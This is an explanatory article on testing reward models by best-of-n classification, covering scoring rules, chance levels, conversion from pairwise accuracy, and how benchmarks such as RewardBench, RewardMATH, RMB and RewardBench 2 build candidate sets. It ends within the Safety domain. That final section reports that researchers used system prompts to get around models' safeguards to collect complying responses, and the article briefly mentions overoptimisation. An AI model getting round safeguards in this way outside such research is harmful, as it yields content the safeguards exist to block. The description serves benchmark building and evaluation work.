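# Testing reward models by best-of-n choice: how the test works and how well it reflects real use

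## What reward models are and how they are used

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to track how good the response is. Developers of language models use these scores when they need many thousands of quality judgements and cannot ask a person for each one. Best-of-n classification tests a reward model by giving it one good response and several worse ones to the same prompt. The model succeeds only if it gives the good response the highest score. People who favour the test say that it resembles how reward models are used in practice, though those uses are more varied than this suggests.

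Reward models were developed because some goals are hard to write down. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a good poem, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these preferences to train language models. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect people's preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model whose responses are scored is usually called the policy.

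### From preferences to scores

An item of preference data consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset. Someone asks who the South African president is. One language model answers "Jacob Zuma", and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The person prefers the second answer, so it becomes the chosen response and the first becomes the rejected response. Such comparisons are popular because choosing between two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one.

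Labellers can also rank more than two responses at a time. For InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, they ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and the developers split each ranking into pairs, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons. Language models can do the labelling too. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained some of their reward models on about 270,000 comparisons from GPT-4o.

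The standard reward model is itself a converted language model. Its developers remove the layer that predicts the next word and put in its place a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into one number. This is a scalar reward model. To train it they need a link between two numbers and one preference, and they take it from a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

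P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ is about 2.72. Dividing 7.39 by their sum gives 0.73, so A should win 73 comparisons in a hundred. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual preference. This penalty is 0.31 if the label is A and 1.31 if it is B. If it is B, the next adjustment moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

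Scores of 102 and 101 would also have given 0.73. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can only identify differences between scores, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself. The two responses in a pair also answer the same prompt, so the data include no direct comparison between a good answer to one question and a good answer to another. The reward model's scores for those answers may well be roughly comparable, since one network produces them all, but the training objective does not require it.

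Some reward models score parts of a response. Outcome reward models estimate, at each word or word fragment, whether the answer will be correct, and process reward models score each step of a chain of reasoning. Developers can average these scores into one number per response, which is all that best-of-n classification requires.

### Generative judges

The alternative to a scalar reward model is a generative judge, a language model that receives instructions, the prompt and one or more responses, and writes a verdict. Lambert reprints a well-known set of instructions from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The judge is told to weigh factors such as helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, to ignore the length and order of the responses, and to finish with a letter for the first assistant, the second, or a tie.

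A scalar model needs little compute because it processes each response once and generates no text, but it also gives no reasons for its scores. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) summarise earlier findings that scalar models are sensitive to superficial features and do poorly on material unlike their training data. They also describe a newer kind of judge that developers train by reinforcement learning to reason before it decides. The evidence on which kind is more accurate is mixed. Lambert writes that judges tend to trail other reward models on benchmarks made for reward models. In Malik and colleagues' results, a fairly small scalar model came first, but judges took three of the next four places.

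Most uses of a reward model need a score for each response, but a pairwise judge only picks the better of two responses. For tasks without a strictly correct answer, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares the responses in pairs and averages the results for each response. This takes a lot of computation because sixteen responses make 120 pairs, whereas a scalar model would need only sixteen passes. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes a method that takes less computation. The judge compares every response with one fixed reference answer, and its confidence that the response would win is used as the score.

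### What developers do with the scores

"Deployment" of a reward model means any use after testing, whereas for a language model it usually means release to users. Much of a reward model's use happens during the training of another model, where users don't see it. The uses differ in how much of the reward model's output they draw on. Lambert's hypothetical example of four responses to a single prompt, with scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, can illustrate most of them.

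Best-of-n sampling is the simplest use. The policy generates n responses to a prompt (the candidates), the reward model scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Here n is four and the user receives the first response. The policy itself does not change; the method buys quality with extra computation at the moment of answering. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, call it widely used, and Lambert says that related techniques often feature in the "Pro" tiers of chat products. The scorer may be a scalar model or a generative judge. Either way, only the top candidate matters. If the reward model had ranked the three losers in some other order, or had given the winner 70 instead of 0.7, the user would have received the same response. (With very many candidates the winner may be one that merely scores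 well, a problem known as overoptimisation.)

Rejection sampling uses the same selection step to produce training data. Developers generate candidates for a large set of prompts, keep those the reward model scores highest, and fine-tune the policy on them as examples of good answers. Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt as typical. Meta used this method in training Llama 2 Chat, its 2023 chat model. If developers keep one candidate per prompt, only the top-scoring one matters, as in best-of-n sampling.

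They may instead keep the highest-scoring candidates overall, whatever the prompt, which requires scores that are comparable across prompts. Lambert's full example has five prompts with four candidates each. Keeping the best candidate for each prompt gives five training examples, one per prompt. The five highest scores out of all twenty include two candidates for the third prompt, with scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and none for the fifth, where the best candidate scored only 0.6. The policy may have answered the fifth prompt badly, or the reward model may just give lower scores to that sort of prompt, which Bradley-Terry training allows.

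Developers can also use reward models to filter data. They score a large set of existing prompts and responses and discard whatever falls below a threshold. Every score matters, but only for whether it falls above or below the threshold. There may be just one response per prompt, in which case there are no competing responses to compare.

Reward models can also help build training pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO doesn't use a reward model during training. It adjusts the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, making the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. A reward model or a judge can decide which response is which. From the four candidates above, a developer might take the one that scored 0.7 as chosen and the one that scored 0.2 as rejected. The reward model must then be right that the second response is worse, as well as identify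 the top candidate. How much worse it is may matter a good deal. Lambert describes a line of work called Delta Learning, based on the idea that the difference between the two responses matters more than exactly which models wrote them. The developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took their chosen responses from a language model with 32 billion parameters and their rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion, so model size determined the labels.

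Policy-gradient training is what most people mean by the last step of RLHF, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is its best-known algorithm. The policy generates responses and the reward model scores every one of them. The algorithm compares each score with the level it expected, then makes the response more probable if the score lay above that level and less probable if it lay below. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which Liu and colleagues compare to regularisation in statistics, restrains the policy from chasing high scores into strange territory. In outline, training maximises

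average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

In this procedure, every response changes the policy, not just the one with the highest score. PPO estimates the expected level with an additional network, but a related algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), uses the average score of several responses to the same prompt. The four scores here average 0.425. Leaving aside a rescaling step, GRPO adjusts the policy according to each response's difference from that average, which is +0.275 for the first, −0.125 for the second, +0.075 for the third and −0.225 for the fourth. Now suppose that the reward model had mixed up the two middle responses, giving the better one 0.3 and the worse one 0.5. Best-of-n sampling would still return the same response, so the mistake would go unnoticed, but GRPO would make the worse response more likely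 and the better one less likely. A response far above the expected level also changes the policy more than one just above it.

### Learned rewards beside checkable ones

In 2022, the reward model supplied the whole signal for reinforcement learning in recipes like InstructGPT's, but much of the signal now comes from other sources. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a program with tests, a simple checker can determine whether the response is right. Training on these results, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has driven the development of reasoning models since DeepSeek's R1 in 2025. Lambert now treats RLHF as one component of post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on raw text.

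Learned reward models are still used for tasks that a checker cannot grade. The final stage of DeepSeek's recipe for R1 combined verifiable rewards for reasoning problems with reward models trained on preferences for general use. *Step 3.5 Flash* describes a similar division in 2026. Its developers used rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and a learned pairwise judge for tasks without a checkable answer. They graded search tasks with a language model that looked for the right entities in the response.

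Models sometimes supply the reward even on tasks where a program could check the answer. For science and mathematics questions with an answer key, the same developers preferred a model-based verifier to a standard answer-matching program, and reported an average gain of 2.0% over 450 training steps. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* goes further and uses a language model as the reward model on verifiable tasks as well; in its experiments, this beat both RLHF and verifiable rewards by wide margins. These are developers' reports on their own methods, and the makers of the most advanced models do not publish full recipes, so it is hard to tell from outside how much of their training relies on learned rewards. The published recipes, however, give no sign that developers are abandoning reward models.

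### Why developers want a cheap test

The choice of reward model can greatly affect the policy that training produces. Kawabata and Sugawara prepared DPO training for the same policy with each of two reward models, both trained on the same preference data. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of chat quality, the policy's length-corrected win rate rose from 12.8% to 19.0% with one reward model and to 25.0% with the other.

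Finding this out by direct trial is slow. For rejection sampling, it means generating and scoring the candidates, fine-tuning the policy and then evaluating it. Lambert also recommends a second run on randomly selected candidates to check that the reward model contributed anything. PPO needs even more computing because it uses up to four large models: the policy, a frozen copy of its starting point, the reward model and the network that estimates expected scores. The result also depends on settings unrelated to the reward model, and a developer may have to repeat the run to get them right. Few developers could afford hundreds of PPO runs. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models for their study and tried 113 reward models, their own and other people's, in best-of-n sampling. They ran PPO with only 17, partly because of the cost and partly because they left out reward models that split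 text into tokens differently from the policy.

A test on stored, labelled responses avoids nearly all of this. It requires no training and no new responses from the policy. The reward model only scores a few thousand responses, and the same set can be reused to test later reward models.

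## How the test is scored and what the number of candidates changes

Each item in a best-of-n classification test has a prompt and n candidate responses, one chosen and n − 1 rejected. The item counts as 1 if the reward model gives the chosen response a higher score than every rejected one, and as 0 otherwise. The test result is the average over all items.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, state the rule formally. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the chosen response, y₁⁻ to y_K⁻ for the K = n − 1 rejected ones, and r for the reward model's score. Over M items,

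accuracy = (1/M) × Σ 1[ max r(x, y_k⁻) < r(x, y⁺) ]

The maximum runs over the rejected responses, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Only the highest rejected score appears in the formula, because a chosen response that scores above it also scores above the rest. The definition requires the chosen response to be strictly better than each rejected one by the ground truth reward, the true quality that the reward model should approximate. A prompt with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", therefore cannot be an ordinary test item. Malik and colleagues put such prompts in a separate part of their benchmark, with its own scoring rule.

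When there is only one rejected response, the test measures pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) used this two-response format in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* for RewardBench, the predecessor of Malik and colleagues' benchmark.

In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write the larger test as a product. For each rejected response, they record 1 if the reward model picks the chosen response over it and 0 if not. They then multiply these values, so a single 0 makes the product 0. For a scalar reward model, the product equals the result of the maximum rule. The product also works for a generative judge that only compares two responses at a time, but there it can give different results.

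In an invented example, the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the chosen response, which says Canberra, scores 1.8. A confident paragraph about Sydney scores 2.1, a short answer naming Melbourne scores 0.4, and an irrelevant reply scores −0.7. The reward model scores the chosen response above two of the three rejected ones, so its pairwise accuracy is 67%. Its best-of-n result is 0 because the Sydney paragraph scored highest. The result would still be 0 if the Sydney paragraph had scored 50, or if all three rejected responses had scored above the Canberra answer.

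Shang and colleagues object that this rule counts all wrong rankings as equally harmful. For reward models that will train a policy, they propose a variant in which an item also passes if every rejected response scores below the average for the policy's own responses to that prompt. The variant passes these items because policy-gradient training generally doesn't make a response more likely when its score is below average. The item in the Australian example would pass if that average were 2.5. The variant requires fresh samples from a particular policy, so the same reward model can get different results with different policies.

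### Chance levels

If a reward model's scores were unrelated to quality, each of the n candidates would be equally likely to score highest. The chance level is therefore 1/n, or 50% for pairs, 25% for four candidates and 12.5% for eight. Malik and colleagues give the lower chance level as a reason for using four candidates instead of two. It leaves more room between guessing and a perfect score, which matters most on hard material. On their items about precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u", several reward models near the top of the overall ranking score only about 42%, which is still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

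A reward model that scores below chance has learned something systematically wrong. As a control, Malik and colleagues trained some reward models on reversed preferences, and one of them scored 6.1% on the benchmark.

Some tests vary n from item to item. In RMB, each chosen response has at least two rejected ones, and some have more. The chance level is then the average of 1/n over the items, which is about 27% for a test with equal numbers of three-candidate and five-candidate items. A single score from such a test is hard to interpret without knowing how many items have each n.

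### From pairwise accuracy to best-of-n accuracy

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines pairwise accuracy relative to a particular distribution of response pairs, so the same reward model has different accuracies on different collections. Converting between pairwise and best-of-n scores therefore only makes sense if both come from the same items, with each chosen response compared with its own rejected responses. This matters especially when comparing an older benchmark of pairs with a newer best-of-n benchmark.

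Even then, pairwise accuracy only gives a range. Suppose a test has 100 items with four candidates each, which makes 300 pairs, and the reward model gets 90% of the pairs right. It has made 30 mistakes. If each mistake falls in a different item, 30 items fail and the best-of-n accuracy is 70%. If the mistakes come in threes, only 10 items fail and it is 90%. In general, with p for pairwise accuracy,

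1 − (n − 1)(1 − p) ≤ best-of-n accuracy ≤ p

The lower limit holds because each wrong pair can make at most one item fail. The upper limit holds because a failed item contains at most n − 1 wrong pairs.

An extra assumption narrows the range. Suppose that, once the chosen response's score s is known, the rejected scores are independent draws from one distribution. Let F(s) be the probability that a single draw falls below s. The probability that all n − 1 draws fall below it is F(s) to the power n − 1. Best-of-n accuracy is the average of this quantity over the chosen scores, while pairwise accuracy is the average of F(s) itself. Jensen's inequality says that the average of such a power is at least the power of the average, so

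best-of-n accuracy ≥ p^(n−1)

For example, if F(s) is 1.0 for half the items and 0.8 for the other half, p is 0.9. The cubes of F(s) are 1 and 0.512, which average 0.756, while 0.9 cubed is 0.729. The average is higher because all the comparisons in an item share one chosen score. When that score is unusually low, the chosen response tends to score below several others at once, and those wrong pairs count as only one wrong item.

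If chosen and rejected scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, a pairwise accuracy of 0.9 corresponds to a gap of about 1.81 standard deviations between their averages. Numerical integration then gives a best-of-four accuracy of about 0.78. The table shows how the figures change with n when pairwise accuracy stays at 0.9.

| Candidates (n) | Chance level | Lowest possible | p^(n−1) | Normal scores | Highest possible |
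|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

So a reward model can lose twelve points in moving from pairs to sets of four without having become any worse.

### Why uneven items break the conversion

These estimates assume that items are alike, but some prompts are much harder than others, and some rejected responses to the same prompt are much harder to rule out than others. These two differences shift the score in opposite directions.

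Suppose a reward model gets every pair right on 80% of the items and guesses at random on the rest. Its pairwise accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, and its best-of-four accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. The drop is small because all its mistakes fall in the same 20% of items.

Suppose instead that each item has two hopeless rejected responses and one near miss. The reward model always scores the preferred response above the hopeless ones, and scores it above the near miss 70% of the time. Its pairwise accuracy is (1 + 1 + 0.7)/3, again 0.90, but its best-of-four accuracy is only 0.70. This is lower than the 0.729 that the independent-draws formula gives, because the near miss and the hopeless responses do not come from the same distribution.

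The pairwise figure alone does not distinguish these two cases. The near-miss case also shows a weakness in the chance level, which is nominally 25% for those items. A reward model that could only recognise the hopeless responses, and guessed between the other two, would score 50%. Adding weak rejected responses lowers the nominal chance level without making the test harder for any reward model that can already spot them.

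Wrong labels can lower scores more as n grows. If a rejected response is better than the chosen one, a perfect reward model fails the item. The range given earlier for the reward model's mistakes also applies to label errors. If 5% of the pairs in a four-candidate test have the wrong label, a perfect reward model would score between 85% and 95%, depending on how the errors cluster, compared with 95% on pairs. Label noise of this size is plausible, since Lambert and colleagues report that disagreement between annotators limits accuracy on some older preference test sets to between 60% and 70%.

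### Scoring a generative judge

Zhou and colleagues show their generative judges two responses at a time and collect a verdict of A or B, so a best-of-n item with three rejected responses takes three separate verdicts. A judge that guessed at random would get all three right, and so pass the item, with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. A scalar model with random scores would pass a quarter of the same items. Both get half of their pairs right, but the scalar model uses one score for the chosen response in all three comparisons, while the judge guesses each one independently. Using 25% as the chance level for both would therefore make a randomly guessing judge look worse than chance.

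The same effect puts better judges at a disadvantage. A judge that is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, passes 73% of four-candidate items, against about 78% for an equally accurate scalar model with normal scores. Real mistakes are probably not fully independent, since an odd feature of the chosen response may mislead the judge in every comparison. Still, the effect may partly explain why judges' accuracy fell more than scalar models' in Zhou and colleagues' results when the test moved from pairs to larger sets. On harmlessness, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was ahead of the scalar model Eurus-RM-7B on pairs (76.4% against 69.3%) but behind it on best-of-n items (51.8% against 54.3%). Other factors may also have contributed. The pair and best-of-n sets contain different comparisons, and Zhou and colleagues note that judges sometimes gave neutral verdicts on harmful material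 because of their own safety policies.

Separate verdicts can also be inconsistent. A judge may pick the Canberra answer over the Melbourne answer, the Melbourne answer over the Sydney paragraph, and the Sydney paragraph over the Canberra answer. No set of scores could produce these verdicts. Under the product rule, the item fails because the chosen response lost once. But in a knockout tournament that began with the Melbourne answer against the Sydney paragraph, the Melbourne answer would win that match and then lose the final to the Canberra answer. Whether this judge would find the best response in real use depends on the order of the matches, which the test does not measure.

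Malik and colleagues avoid the 1/8 problem in two ways. They either show the judge all four responses together and ask for the best, or ask it to rate each response separately from 1 to 10. Judges often give several responses the same rating, so the chosen response earns half a point if it shares the top rating with one other response, a third if it shares it with two, and a quarter if it shares it with three. This partial credit keeps the chance level at 25%. Under Shang and colleagues' strict definition, a tie is a failure, so a judge that gave random whole-number ratings from 1 to 10 would pass only about 20% of the time. For each judge, Malik and colleagues report the better of its two results, which slightly favours judges.

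### How precise a score is

Each item is either passed or failed, so an accuracy of a on m independent items has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/m). The benchmark by Malik and colleagues has 160 items on precise instructions. A reward model that scores 40% on them has a standard error of 3.9 percentage points and a 95% margin of about 7.6 points either way. A score of 75% on 1,800 items, roughly the size of the whole benchmark, has a standard error of 1.0 point and a margin of 2.0. The benchmark's overall score has a slightly larger error than this because it is a plain average of six subset scores, so small subsets count as much as large ones.

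Two reward models tested on the same items can be compared a little more precisely, because only items that one passes and the other fails contribute to the difference. Suppose one model passes 64 of the 160 items, the other passes 74, and they disagree on 40. The difference is then about 6 percentage points with a standard error of about 4, so it could easily be luck.

The formula also assumes that items are independent, but RMB's are not entirely independent because one prompt can supply several chosen responses, each with its own list of rejected ones. The harmlessness part has 1,677 best-of-n items but only 1,021 prompts, so a reward model confused by one prompt may get several items wrong. The sampling error for this part is therefore probably larger than the formula gives.

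Zhou and colleagues call the best-of-n format more discriminative because reward models' scores spread out more widely on it than on pairs. A wider spread is useful only if the sampling error doesn't grow with it. Under the normal model, reward models with pairwise accuracies of 90% and 88% would score about 78% and 74.5% on sets of four, so the gap grows from 2 points to 3.7. But 1,800 sets of four contain 7,200 responses, enough for 3,600 pairs. At those sizes, the standard error is about 0.5 points on the pairs and 1.0 on the sets of four, so both gaps are a little under four standard errors. Larger sets give more information per item, but in this example they give no more per response. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), which compares tests with five responses per prompt to tests with two, notes that this comparison can be unfair unless both tests contain the same total number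 of responses.

### What other measures pick up

In **a live best-of-n sampling run**, developers do best-of-n sampling with a policy and measure how good the selected responses are. This measure's name causes the most confusion. Zhou and colleagues treat it as a separate kind of evaluation. It needs outside feedback on the selected responses, and developers must collect that feedback again when the reward model or the policy changes.

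The score also means something different. Suppose four candidates have true qualities of 9, 8.5, 5 and 2 on a ten-point scale, and the reward model selects the second. In a live run the result is 8.5, a loss of half a point. In a classification test the result is 0, just as it would be if the reward model had selected the worst candidate. A live run thus shows how much a mistake costs with a particular policy. It may also contain several good candidates, or none. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, generated 32 responses per prompt and labelled each as correct or incorrect. Selecting any correct response earned full credit, so the chance level was the policy's own share of correct responses, not 1/32. They discarded prompts on which all the responses were right or all were wrong, because no reward model could make a difference there. (They also traced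 the results as the number of candidates grew.)

A low score in a live run may result from the policy producing few good responses to choose from. Best-of-n classification removes this uncertainty by always including one good response, but it doesn't measure how often the policy would produce one in use.

A rank correlation such as Kendall's tau compares the reward model's ordering of all the candidates with the true one. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D. A reward model that ranks them A, D, C, B passes the best-of-n item because it puts A first, but it has three pairs right and three wrong, so its tau is 0. Another that ranks them B, A, C, D fails the item but has a tau of 0.67. The first ordering is better for returning one answer to a user. Mistakes among B, C and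 D also matter for GRPO, which uses every score in the group, and for picking a rejected response for DPO, and only the rank correlation reflects them. Computing it requires true rankings of the lower candidates, which a test with one chosen response and several rejected ones doesn't have.

Frick and colleagues also report Spearman and Kendall correlations, which compare a ranking of 20 language models based on the reward model's outputs with one based on human votes. But a reward model could rank the 20 models well on average and still often select the wrong response to an individual prompt.

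The **area under the ROC curve** treats the reward model as a classifier of responses into correct and incorrect. It equals the probability that a randomly selected correct response scores above a randomly selected incorrect one, with ties counting half. The two responses may come from different prompts, unlike in pairwise accuracy. Suppose that on one prompt the correct response scores 5 and the incorrect ones 4, 3 and 2, while on another the correct response scores 1 and the incorrect ones 0, −1 and −2. The reward model passes both best-of-n items, but the correct response that scores 1 loses to three incorrect ones from the other prompt, so the area is 9/12, or 0.75. Someone who filters data with a single threshold couldn't keep both correct responses without also keeping those three incorrect ones. Neither best-of-n classification nor a rank correlation within each prompt would reveal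 this problem.

Before calculating the area, Frick and colleagues rescale the scores for each prompt so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. In the example, this makes the two sets of scores identical and raises the area to 1. Rescaling is reasonable for comparing how well reward models separate correct from incorrect responses to the same prompt, but it removes the differences between prompts that would affect results under a fixed threshold.

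## How benchmarks build the candidate sets

A best-of-n test needs prompts, several responses to each prompt and a way of deciding which response is best. The benchmarks in the table below put these together in very different ways. RewardBench (Lambert and colleagues, 2024) is the older kind, with one rejected response per item. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, October 2024) introduced RewardMATH. Zhou and colleagues released RMB the same month, and Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in 2025.

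| Benchmark | Items | Rejected responses per item | Who wrote the candidates | Who decided which is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 1 | Language models and people | Existing ratings or known errors, with human checks |
| RewardMATH | 483 | 9 | Language models | The known answer to the problem |
| RMB | 3,786, plus separate pairs | 2 or more | 14 language models | GPT-4 Turbo |
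| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 3, except in one domain | Mostly 20 language models | Different methods for different domains |

### RewardBench and its single pairs

Before RewardBench, developers mostly tested reward models on leftover comparisons from older preference datasets. Lambert and colleagues wanted pairs in which one response was better for a reason that people could verify, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other response. They took most of their material from existing benchmarks and sorted it into four sections: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. They added about 17,000 comparisons from the older datasets as a fifth section, which counts half as much as each of the others because its labels are noisy.

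Many of the chat pairs are easy. A hundred of them set a response from GPT-4 Turbo against one from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, and others set a response rated 10 out of 10 against one rated 1. Chat Hard relies mainly on LLMBar, which includes many pairs made to fool generative judges. Its rejected responses may be well written but answer a slightly different prompt. In Safety, the chosen response is usually a refusal and the rejected one is harmful. In 250 pairs, however, the prompt is harmless but contains alarming words, and the refusal is the rejected response, so a reward model can't succeed just by favouring refusals. The Reasoning section pairs correct code with buggy code in six programming languages, and human solutions to maths problems with wrong solutions from a language model.

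The easy sections soon stopped distinguishing good reward models. Of the 20 best open models in the original results, 18 scored above 90% on Chat. The overall leader, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, averaged 89.0% and scored 97.3% on Reasoning. Scores still varied on Chat Hard, where the leader scored 76.8% and the rest scored between 47% and 69%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench* page now lists the benchmark as saturated.

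### RewardMATH and the problem of style

Kim and colleagues thought that the maths pairs in RewardBench measured the wrong thing. People wrote the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones. *AceMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, explains that human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed. A reward model could therefore do well by preferring short solutions, without checking any mathematics. Kim and colleagues also cite findings that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, the source of these pairs, are wrong. They also argue that ranking a correct solution above a single incorrect one is weak evidence that a reward model can recognise correct solutions.

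RewardMATH has one correct solution and nine incorrect ones per problem. GPT-4 rewrote the correct solution, which removed much of the difference in style, and a variety of language models produced the incorrect ones. Nine rejected responses are easy to collect in maths because a solution with the wrong final answer is plainly worse than a correct one, whereas essays have no final answer to check.

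With ten candidates, the chance level is 10%. Kim and colleagues consider the all-or-nothing rule rather strict, so they also report the mean reciprocal rank. An item scores 1 if the correct solution ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. A reward model that always ranked the correct solution second would have an accuracy of 0% but a mean reciprocal rank of 0.5.

*AceMath* contrasts accuracies above 95% on RewardBench's maths pairs with about 30% or lower for most reward models on RewardMATH. RewardMATH's larger number of candidates can't explain the whole gap. A reward model that passes 30% of its items makes at least one mistake in each of the other 70%, so it gets at most 92% of the individual comparisons right. If the scores follow the normal model used earlier for sets of four, the figure is about 73%. RewardMATH's individual comparisons must therefore be harder than RewardBench's,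 which fits Kim and colleagues' complaint about style.

The order of the reward models changed as well. Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b was among the top scorers on RewardBench's maths pairs, but on RewardMATH it scored below Beaver-7b-v2.0-reward, which had come last on RewardBench. Such a reversal would be surprising if only the number of candidates had changed.

Other researchers can turn the sets back into pairs. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) randomly selects one of the nine incorrect solutions for each problem to pair with the correct one, so random guessing would score 50%. Comparing a reward model's accuracy on these pairs with its accuracy on the full sets would show how much harder the full sets are.

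### RMB and its GPT-4 labels

RMB covers requests without an answer key. Zhou and colleagues took most of their prompts from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, and sorted them into 37 scenarios for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. They removed prompts that a weak model could already handle. Fourteen language models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Vicuna 7B, wrote the candidates. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets each used twelve of these models.

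GPT-4 Turbo labeled the responses in two steps. For each prompt, it first listed up to five features that a good response should have. It then rated every response from 1 to 5, in half-point increments, according to how many of these features it had. Any response that scored higher than at least two others could become the chosen response in a best-of-n item, with lower-rated responses as the rejected ones.

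The chosen response is therefore not always the best one the models wrote. Suppose four responses to a prompt are rated 4.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 2. One item can use the 4.5 response as the chosen response. Another can leave it out and use the 3.5 response as the chosen response, against the last two. This second item tests whether a reward model can tell a fairly good response from weak ones.

To check the labels, Zhou and colleagues asked three people to judge a random sample of pairs. GPT-4's judgments matched theirs on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. For RewardBench's labels, the figures were 74.8% and 89.1%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap on harmlessness to RewardBench's simple choice between a refusal and a harmful response. In RMB, both responses may be safe, and a refusal that offers useful guidance gets a higher rating than a bare refusal.

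The annotators agreed with one another on only 70% of helpfulness pairs and 86% of harmlessness pairs, so some of GPT-4's disagreements with them are not mistakes. In a separate check, Zhou and colleagues kept only comparisons on which all three annotators agreed, and GPT-4's agreement rose to 84.7% for helpfulness and 97.6% for harmlessness. When GPT-4 rated the responses in a single step, without first listing the features, its agreement fell to 76.0% and 85.6%.

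Labels of this quality are a bigger problem for best-of-n items than for pairs. If people reject a quarter of GPT-4's comparisons, they would accept all the comparisons in between 50% and 75% of three-candidate items. This estimate is rough because the best-of-n items may contain clearer differences than the sampled pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best helpfulness score on these items, 70.5%, and errors in the labels may well account for part of the remaining 29.5%. GPT-4o, which is closely related to the model that provided the labels, had the highest overall score. Similar judgments could have helped it, although it scored lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several others on the helpfulness items.

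### RewardBench 2 and its six domains

Malik and colleagues avoided general preference labels because people can reasonably disagree about them. They looked for items in which the rejected responses were identifiably wrong, and kept 1,865 prompts from a pool of about 3,000. About 70% are unreleased prompts that people had typed into chatbots, collected with their consent through WildChat. Most earlier benchmarks reused prompts from tests of language models. If researchers later use those tests to measure how useful a reward model is, the overlap can make the benchmark look more predictive than it is. Malik and colleagues compared their prompts with twenty widely used evaluations and found no overlap.

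Five of the six domains have one chosen and three rejected responses per item. The researchers had to produce and check the wrong answers differently for each of these domains.

**Factuality** has 475 items. Language models answered some prompts normally and were told to include subtle factual errors in their answers to others. In an item about cricket, one rejected response describes an invented "bat-smacking bonus". GPT-4o labelled each response as accurate or inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each set of four. The researchers discarded the items on which the two models disagreed, about 30% of the total. Natural errors were harder for reward models to detect than planted ones, but using only natural errors would have left too few items, so the domain includes both.

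**Precise instruction following** has 160 items, each with an added constraint such as an emoji at the end of every sentence. Each item has four responses, and a program checks that exactly one meets the constraint. All four come from the same language model, because with different models an excellent response that broke the constraint might be compared with a poor one that met it, and it would be unclear which should score higher. For the same reason, Malik and colleagues removed constraints that ruin the writing, such as making each word begin with the next letter of the alphabet.

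**Maths** has 183 items and ranges from school geometry to university chemistry. The questions came from chatbot users, so there were no answer keys. Several language models each wrote five solutions to a question, and the most common final answer became the reference. A small language model compared each solution with the reference, but its judgements were unreliable, so the researchers checked every item themselves. In one item, the user asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The chosen response calls it acute and scalene, while the others call it obtuse.

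**Safety** has 450 items with prompts from CoCoNot, a dataset about when language models should refuse requests. Each item combines one refusal with three responses that comply, for example with a request for a guide to building a tattoo gun at home. GPT-4o applied a rubric for each category of request, and the researchers checked every item. Most newer models refused so reliably that Malik and colleagues had to get many of the complying responses from models with weak safeguards, or use system prompts to get around other models' safeguards. They left out categories where the right behaviour is disputed. A reward model that always preferred refusals would apparently do well here, since the domain lacks the harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which RewardBench uses to detect this.

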